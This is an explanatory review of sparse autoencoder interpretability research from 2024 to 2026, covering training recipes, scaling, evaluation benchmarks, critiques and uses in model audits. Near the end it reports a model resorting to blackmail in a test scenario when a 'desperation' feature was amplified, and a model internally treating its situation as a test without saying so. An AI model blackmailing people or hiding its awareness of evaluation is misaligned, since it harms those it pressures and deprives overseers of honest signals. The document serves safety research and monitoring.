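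Fewer than 1% of features failed to activate on 10 million samples at the end of training, and neither resampling nor ghost grads lowered the loss further. Introducing the penalty gradually may be part of the reason, since it gives features 10,000 steps to find useful directions before the penalty reaches full strength. But the team had not tested every setting separately, and thought some were probably unnecessary.

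The published results come from small models, with 131,072 features in each SAE. Each cell gives L0, then loss recovered:

| Activations | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 5$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 99.6; 98.3% | 38.7; 96.4% | 20.1; 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264.0; 96.8% | 69.9; 92.9% | 26.5; 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 81.6; 95.7% | 33.2; 90.4% | 8.7; 83.9% |

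In the residual stream, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cuts the number of active features by almost 90% and lowers loss recovered by about 12 percentage points. The table does not show which row or column has the most interpretable features. L0 was also unstable. In some cases, training twice as long with half as many features lowered L0 by 30% but changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%. The team therefore judged changes to the recipe by the training loss, and generally favored any that consistently lowered it by at least 1%. It warned that this work did not address the fact that a low loss is not the final aim.

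### Training loss as a guide to scale

The same loss guided decisions about how large an SAE to train and for how long. The compute needed to train an SAE on a given model is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, an SAE with more features gets fewer steps. Jack Lindsey and four colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with many combinations of feature count and training steps on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, and looked for the combination that gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

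Researchers had already used this approach, known as scaling laws, to plan language model training. It works if the best results follow a simple curve, so that researchers can use small runs to predict the results of large ones. In a power law, for instance, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. If the first tenfold increase cuts the loss by 20%, a hundredfold increase cuts it by 36%.

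Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found roughly this pattern over the range they tested in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The best number of features and of steps also followed approximate power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. The best learning rate fell as the budget grew. They used these trends to choose the number of steps and the learning rates to try for their largest SAE.

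Lindsey and his co-authors called the loss a useful proxy, but researchers cannot use it to choose $\lambda$, the weight on sparsity, because losses with different values of $\lambda$ are not comparable. The team instead chose $\lambda$ by looking at which features were most useful for interpretation. They also warned that the link between loss and usefulness is imperfect and might break down in large enough SAEs, and they advised others to keep inspecting features by hand.

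### Removing and doubling features

Inspection, however, cannot show whether a model uses the features that people find meaningful. Lindsey tested this in the April issue with an SAE on the same four-layer transformer. For each feature, he sampled tokens on which it was active, set its activation to zero or doubled it, and ran the rest of the model on the altered residual stream. He then compared the average rise in loss with the effect of control perturbations.

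One control was a change in a random direction. Lindsey thought it was weak, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others and an SAE will tend to place its features in the important ones. He added a stronger control and several structured perturbations of the same size as the feature removals. He concluded that models respond to feature values significantly more than would be expected by chance, and that features are "levers" that strongly affect a model's output, though he called the results preliminary.

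Lee and Heimersheim (2024) note in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that removing features had a much greater effect in Lindsey's experiment than the other perturbations, including doubling. Removing a feature subtracts part of what the model had computed. They found that in GPT-2 small, perturbations that subtract the original activation change the output more than those that do not, even when no SAE is involved. Some of the effect of removing a feature may therefore come from the subtraction rather than from anything special about the feature's direction.

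Their own comparison avoids subtraction by pushing the residual stream along the directions of features that were not active in the text. As a control, they used the difference between two artificial activations with realistic variation. Feature directions always had more effect than random ones. Against the realistic control, the result depended on the type of SAE and on its L0, and features from sparser SAEs had more effect. Lindsey's conclusion therefore holds against random directions but only sometimes against the stricter, realistic control. *Finding features in transformers*, a later forum report, is less favourable. SAE directions behaved much like random ones, while a direction computed from the average difference between English and Mandarin text had an effect at much smaller perturbations.

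The choice of control also affects how damaging SAE errors appear. Wes Gurnee had found that replacing GPT-2 small's activations with an SAE's reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than random errors of the same size did, and he called the SAE errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced this gap, but it mostly disappeared when they used realistic perturbations instead of random ones, though the results varied considerably between layers.

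### Attribution dictionary learning

If the aim is to find directions that matter to the model, an SAE could take this into account during training. Olah, Templeton, Bricken and Jermyn proposed this as an open problem in the April issue. They see features as having two sides: looking back towards the input, a feature represents something, and looking forward to the output, it acts on something. An ordinary SAE is trained only on the first. To cover the second, they proposed adding two terms to the usual loss:

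$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i + \alpha \sum_i \left| f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \mathcal{L}_{LM} \right| + \beta \left| (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \mathcal{L}_{LM} \right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the language model's own prediction loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the new terms.

The $\alpha$ term adds up the sizes of the features' attribution scores. These are calculated as in March, but for the model's loss instead of a difference between two logits. The term pushes the SAE towards explanations in which only a few features affect the prediction. A feature that is strongly active but has no estimated effect adds nothing to this term, although it still adds to the L1 penalty.

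The $\beta$ term applies the same estimate to what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose the gradient is (0.6, 0.8). Errors of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) both have a squared length of 1, so ordinary SAE training penalises them equally. The estimated effect on the model's loss is 1 for the first error and 0 for the second, so the $\beta$ term penalises only the first.

Both terms have the same weaknesses as the attribution score. In a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, the features seemed about as good as ordinary ones, but the four researchers did not consider this result conclusive.

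Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea differently in *Features that Make a Difference*. Their SAE keeps a fixed number of features active on each token and uses gradients to help choose them, instead of adding terms to the loss. At a given sparsity, its reconstructions preserved more of the model's performance. They also found evidence that its features were, on average, better for steering a model's output.

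### Scaling to Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three ordinary SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there. All three SAEs used a $\lambda$ of 5, had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

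| Features in the SAE | Dead features | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Only the smallest SAE came close to April's low rate of dead features. The test was the same as in April and counted a feature as dead if it did not activate on 10 million tokens. The third SAE had eight times as many features as the second, but only a little over four times as many live ones. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training might reduce the problem. They did not report trying resampling or ghost grads on these SAEs, so the case for dropping both methods rests on runs where few features were dying anyway.

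The result also shows a limit of using the training loss as a proxy. Templeton and colleagues had found that a low loss tends to go with fewer dead features, but their larger SAEs had lower losses and a much higher share of dead features.

Dead features matter because the number of live ones largely determines which concepts an SAE can find. The team looked for features for individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each word appeared in text similar to the training data. An SAE became more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with around a billion live features. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about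 60% of them in the largest SAE.

### Judging and testing the features

The formulas that Bricken and colleagues had used to recognise Arabic or DNA do not work for abstract concepts. Templeton and colleagues instead gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, a description of a feature and samples of text on which the feature fired, and asked it to rate how well they matched from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant that the description was irrelevant to the text, 1 that it was only vaguely related or matched a distant part of the text, 2 that it fitted loosely or matched nearby words, and 3 that it cleanly identified the text that activated the feature.

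The team scored roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Strong activations matched the features' descriptions well, and weak ones matched much less well. The bridge feature, for example, also activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The team had chosen these four features because they were easy to interpret. It also compared randomly chosen features with randomly chosen neurons and found that the features were significantly more specific.

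Sensitivity remained difficult to test because doing so requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. As a basic check, the team found that the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge, in several languages.

To test whether features affect behaviour, the researchers fixed one at an artificial value on every token. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged so that it did not disturb the model. Setting the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation made Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Activating a feature for errors in code made the model invent an error message for correct code, and setting it to a strongly negative value made the model predict the output of faulty code as if the fault were absent. These tests are stronger evidence than examples of activating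 text, because the researchers had named the features before seeing their effects. But most of the tests needed values outside a feature's normal range, so we learn less from them about what the feature does in ordinary use.

The study also included a check that the March sports experiment lacked. For two prompts, the team removed every active feature one at a time and measured the true effect of each removal. These effects had a correlation of about 0.8 with the attribution scores, but only 0.12 with how active the features were. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features with the largest effects on the answer, Sacramento, included ones for Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers, California and capital cities. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so a search by activation would probably have missed it. When the team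 asked for the Lakers' biggest rival instead, the Lakers feature still affected the answer but the California feature hardly did. Templeton and colleagues described the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate steps.

### Limitations and reception

Templeton and colleagues listed many limitations. They still had no objective measure of success, and they believed shrinkage significantly harmed performance. They thought Sonnet might have orders of magnitude more features than they had found, and that finding them all with current methods would take more compute than training Sonnet did. They found features related to deception, flattery, biological weapons and other dangers, but said they had not shown that any of them was useful for safety.

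Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, considered this last gap the main problem. On 5 May he had published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. By his count in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), the study fulfilled three, including a proof of concept for a useful type of task. It did not, for instance, find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as existing methods could. He praised the experiments but objected that they were demonstrations on chosen examples and gave no evidence that SAEs beat other tools at a practical task. He also began to suspect that the research served Anthropic's image more than safety.

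One reader defending the study argued that Anthropic was right to test scale first, because outside researchers could run many of the missing comparisons but could not train SAEs on a model like Sonnet. Another asked whether steering was not already a practical task. Casper replied that a fair test would mean choosing a set of changes in advance, then trying to make them both with SAEs and with fine-tuning and other established methods. He admitted that this comparison would be hard to design because an SAE takes so many resources to train before anyone can use it.

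The study did include one small comparison, in an appendix. For seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked, the team also built a steering direction from a few contrasting examples. These directions worked about as well as the features in two cases and failed in five. The result favours features, but the team had selected cases where features succeeded, and it acknowledged that the other method might match or beat them with more examples. Casper's objection therefore still applies to the study as a whole, though the missing comparisons are not enough to support his suspicion about motives.

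Aizi (2024), in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, criticised the features themselves. He estimated from the published graph that at least 90% of the bridge feature's activations were weak, and that the typical activation scored 0, meaning it was irrelevant to the bridge. An alarm that went off whenever such a feature was active would mostly give false alarms. Templeton and colleagues had argued that weak activations matter less because strong ones have the most influence on the model, and that setting the weakest to zero improves specificity with little loss of accuracy. This reasonably defends the feature's name, but an alarm would still need a threshold, and a high one would miss real cases.

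Aizi also compared the published lists of safety-related features and found that only 7 of the 22 features listed for the smallest SAE had counterparts in the list for the largest. He took this as evidence that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. But the lists were selections, so a feature missing from the largest SAE's list may still exist in that SAE.

Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, thought the features fired on irrelevant text and fired too weakly on relevant text. He noted that an L0 of up to 300 was well above the 20 to 100 he had seen recommended. Joseph Bloom, who trains SAEs on open models, replied that many concepts might really be active at once, and that the messiness might come from Sonnet rather than the SAE. Neither could settle the question without an independent measure of quality.

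In June, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposed several such measures. It also reported clean scaling laws for SAEs trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4, with up to 16 million features. Larger SAEs generally did better on the new measures as well as on the loss.

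## August 2024 to December 2026: testing whether features are interpretable and useful

In the August 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Jack Lindsey, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic proposed two tests of their own. In both, Claude reads examples of text on which a feature fires and then makes a prediction by choosing between two options, so guessing scores 50%.

### The contrastive test and the sort test

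Researchers often look for a feature by writing two prompts that differ in one concept and checking which features are active on only one of them. Lindsey and his co-authors had noticed that many features found this way make little sense. A "flower" feature might fire on a description of one flower but not on a description of another. The contrastive test measures how common this is:

1. Pick one of about 100 concepts, such as photosynthesis, gaslighting or imbalanced parentheses in code.
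2. Ask a language model for two sentences, one that involves the concept and one that does not but is otherwise as similar as possible.
3. Find features that are active on only one of the two sentences.
4. Show the judge other texts that activate the feature, together with the two sentences, and ask which sentence activates it.

The score is the percentage of correct answers. A second version weights each answer by the feature's activation, as a fraction of its maximum. If the judge is right about an activation at 90% of the maximum and wrong about one at 10%, the plain score is 50% and the weighted score is 90%. Weak activations, which had matched their features' descriptions poorly in Claude 3 Sonnet, count less in the weighted score.

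In the sort test, the judge sees the texts that most strongly activate each of two features, then decides which feature a further text is more likely to activate. Lindsey and his co-authors wanted to know whether a feature's strongest examples predict what else activates it. They also wanted to know whether a judge can tell related features apart, because SAEs contain clusters of features that seem to represent similar concepts but fire in different contexts. However, the version they ended up relying on pairs features at random. The two features are usually unrelated, so this version reveals little about whether a judge can tell apart features in the same cluster.

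### Six variants and the return of the tanh penalty

By this time other groups had published several SAE designs that avoid shrinkage. Most reconstructed activations better at a given L0, but February's tanh SAEs had also scored well on the usual measures, even though their features were hard to interpret. Templeton, Conerly, Lindsey, Cunningham and Andrew Persic therefore used the new tests to compare six variants, including a tanh SAE, on a medium-sized model. Their standard SAE had about 260,000 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. They used Claude 3 Haiku as the judge.

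The new designs did better than ordinary SAEs and differed little from one another in performance. Templeton and his co-authors doubted that their tests could detect such small differences. They suggested that ease of use or reliability at larger scale might matter more when choosing between the designs.

The way the team chose its metrics makes the result less convincing. They trained ordinary SAEs with different numbers of features and training tokens, plotted many candidate metrics against the total loss, and kept three that improved reliably as the loss fell. They already believed strongly that a lower loss means better features. But if features had become worse as the loss fell, the team would have discarded a metric that correctly showed this, because it would have looked unreliable.

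The procedure is not entirely circular, because the judge's accuracy doesn't follow from the loss by definition. The tests could have ranked the six variants in any order. The prior is also most plausible when comparing SAEs of a single design, as the team did, and less safe to assume across designs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers who had built classifiers out of SAE features warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

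The tanh SAE now had about as many very frequent features as the other variants, and those features were about as interpretable. The team's best guess was that the April training recipe had solved the problem, but they did not test which change was responsible. The February failure may therefore have had more to do with the earlier recipe than with the tanh penalty.

### The January 2025 recipe

In January 2025, Anthropic published a new recipe that includes the tanh penalty. It also replaces ReLU with JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues had introduced to SAEs in 2024. Let $a_i$ be the encoder's output for feature $i$ and $\theta_i$ a learned threshold. The feature's activation $f_i$ equals $a_i$ if $a_i$ is above $\theta_i$, and is otherwise zero. This removes weak interference without weakening strong activations, the advantage of thresholds that the March 2024 issue had discussed.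 The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\left(c f_i \lVert W_{d,i} \rVert_2\right) + \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - a_i)\lVert W_{d,i} \rVert_2$$

with $c$ set to 4. Thresholds start at about 1.1. For a decoder column of length one, a feature that barely passes this threshold has a tanh term of 0.9997, and a feature ten times as active has one of almost exactly 1. The sparsity penalty is then close to a direct penalty on L0.

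The threshold has no useful gradient, because moving it slightly usually changes nothing. Training therefore uses an artificial gradient, called a straight-through estimator. When the encoder's output is within 1 of the threshold, this gradient is calculated as if raising the threshold would lower the activation smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used it to adjust only the thresholds, but Anthropic uses it to adjust every part of the SAE.

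The last term, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, applies only to features that do not fire. If a feature has a threshold of 1.1, an encoder output of 0.3 and a decoder column of length one, the term is 0.8 times $\lambda_P$. Training can reduce it by raising the output or lowering the threshold, and either change brings the feature closer to firing. The weight $\lambda_P$ is only 0.000003, because nearly every feature is silent on nearly every token. (Anthropic's own formula has $f_i$ where $a_i$ stands here. But $f_i$ is zero for every silent feature, and the name suggests the value before the threshold.)

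Anthropic found this term extremely helpful for reducing dead features. It also considered the starting biases important and set them so that about 10,000 features fired on each input at first. The sparsity weight then rose throughout training instead of only during the first 5%. Ten months after dropping ghost grads, the team was again using an extra loss term to keep features alive, though the new term was much simpler and needed no second pass through the SAE. As in April, the team had not tested every choice separately.

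### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared designs on a much wider set of tests. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and scored them on eight metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much of the model's predictive performance survives reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use its own description of a feature to predict which texts activate it |
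| Sparse probing | How well one feature, or a few, can classify a known concept |
| Feature absorption | How often a general feature stays silent because a more specific one has taken over its role |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, but not related ones, such as its language |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but spares other subjects |
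| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier for professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one concept harms only the classifier for that concept |

Absorption is a side effect of rewarding sparsity. Every pig is a mammal, so an accurate SAE would activate both its pig feature and its mammal feature on "pig". An SAE can activate one fewer feature by building "mammal" into the pig feature and leaving the mammal feature inactive on pigs. The mammal feature then looks reliable but arbitrarily fails to activate on some mammals.

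The ordinary ReLU SAEs, which followed Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, did worse than other designs on five of the eight metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn small, general dictionaries nested inside larger ones, had the best results on five metrics at typical levels of sparsity, even though they reconstructed activations less accurately than some rivals. Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability in every design. But they also worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and worsened SCR for most other designs. These results complicate the case for scale that Templeton and colleagues had made with Claude 3 Sonnet. A larger dictionary covers more concepts, but may also split them in ways that make individual features less reliable.

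One of the benchmark's authors later audited six of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). The audit scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and used artificial data with known features. SCR and TPP failed. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On the artificial data, SCR scores with many features removed were negatively correlated with true quality. TPP with 50 features removed averaged 0.094, but a difference between single runs on two SAEs would have to reach 0.083 to be meaningful.

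The other metrics performed better but rarely distinguished similar SAEs. Among four versions of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 scores showed differences clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the rest was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The evidence for the Matryoshka design's lead in SAEBench is therefore somewhat weaker, although that lead is also based on sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, and Chanin did not audit absorption. Researchers had wanted to replace reconstruction error as a measure of SAE quality, but Chanin found no other metric that distinguished SAEs as clearly.

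### Google DeepMind's negative results

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a project centred on that comparison. They argued that SAEs, if they are a real advance, should already be competitive on some task that people care about for other reasons. The task they chose was detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests that use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

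The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on a model's activations. A probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. Smith and colleagues expected a classifier restricted to a few SAE features to rely on the relevant concepts and therefore work better on unfamiliar data. They trained on 4,046 examples from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested on 3,850 from different datasets, including jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

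The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Those with more features did nearly as well as the probe on familiar data but fell behind on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

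Part of the problem was that the SAEs had discarded relevant information. A linear probe trained on SAE reconstructions, instead of the original activations, lost only 0.002 on familiar test data but 0.048 on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues also considered that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not help.

The probe did so well on this task that SAEs had almost no room to improve on it. SAEs had also helped the probe by revealing a problem in the data. In an early version, only the harmless requests included questions, and the team noticed this because a question-mark feature separated the two groups so well. It then cleaned the data for both methods. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods without SAEs can also detect problems of this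 kind.

In the same update, Smith and colleagues pointed out a flaw in averaging interpretability scores over all features. An SAE would have an excellent average score if thousands of its features each responded to one pair of words, even if a few incomprehensible features fired constantly and did most of the reconstruction. They recommended also weighting each feature by how often it fires. They traced the features that fire too often in JumpReLU SAEs to the L0 penalty, which depends only on the average number of features active per token. Two features that each fire on 5% of tokens therefore incur the same penalty as one that fires on 10% and one that never fires. Adding a term based on the square of each feature's frequency removed most of these overactive features but made reconstruction slightly worse.

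Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research lower priority because of this project and similar findings by other groups. The team thought the field had probably put too much effort into SAEs, but still expected them to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, described a broader move from reverse-engineering whole models to solving specific safety problems.

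### SAEs in model audits

The strongest case for SAEs concerns situations where researchers do not know in advance what they are looking for, unlike when they are detecting harmful requests. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson of Anthropic's fellows programme describe the usual procedure. Researchers find a transcript in which a model behaves in a worrying way, then look for important features that are active in it, such as features for distress or for awareness of being tested. They can use those features to monitor other transcripts or to trace what caused the behaviour. Researchers cannot use a linear probe to discover which concepts are relevant, because they have to choose a concept before training the probe. However, the continued use of SAEs for this purpose is weaker evidence of their usefulness than a comparison with other methods of exploration.

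The procedure is also unwieldy. If 50 features are active on each token, a 500-token answer produces 25,000 activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, which would leave 50 activations for the same answer. In one test conversation, the user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The strongest ordinary features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

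They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the features of both kinds of SAE. Given only a turn's features, the judge picked the right turn from ten candidates 95% of the time with ordinary features, which often point to specific phrases, and 74% of the time with turn-averaged ones. But it preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of the turn 77% of the time. Auditors who want to know what kind of thing happened in a long transcript may accept the lower accuracy.

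A more basic difficulty is that a feature's label may not match what the feature does. In the May 2026 issue, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner of Anthropic looked at two features that both fire on "green" and promote green-related words. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mattered when they asked for green's hex value, the code for the colour on web pages. Both features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates a model's MLP layers.

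Goel and her co-authors collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. It scored 0.457 when given the texts that most strongly activate each feature, which researchers usually use to name features. Adding the words each feature promotes improved the score only to 0.446. Adding a list of the later features that each one influences, instead of the promoted words, gave 0.381, and all three together gave 0.355. The groups were deliberately difficult, so the usual descriptions will often do better. But researchers may well face several similar candidates in an audit. Of several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, only one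 made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario when researchers amplified it, and its connections had suggested that it would.

The researchers ranked those connections partly by how often the features fire together, because the raw weights between features can mislead. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect set of features would have this problem, because features affect one another through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. A large weight can therefore connect two features that never interact in practice.

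### Reading models without SAEs

Researchers now have alternatives to sparse autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version of its Jacobian lens, which uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts at each layer with a single linear map.

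Researchers at the company Goodfire went further and questioned why the field had turned to SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in a model with later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data. Cammarata concluded that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

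In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a large open language model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge could tell a text that activates it from random text 95% of the time.

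These results weaken the assumption, which Bricken and colleagues shared in 2023, that single neurons are a poor place to start. But the 95% score came from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test. The same score would be far more impressive on the contrastive test of August 2024, which used pairs of nearly identical sentences. The result on weak activations is familiar, since SAE features are also clearest when strongly active. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that the results depend heavily on which texts the researchers used, and asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers most need explanations that stay accurate on unusual inputs like these.

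Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, the ambition behind its work on SAEs. Over the past year, it had shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason Lindsey gives is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitoring activations directly more urgent.
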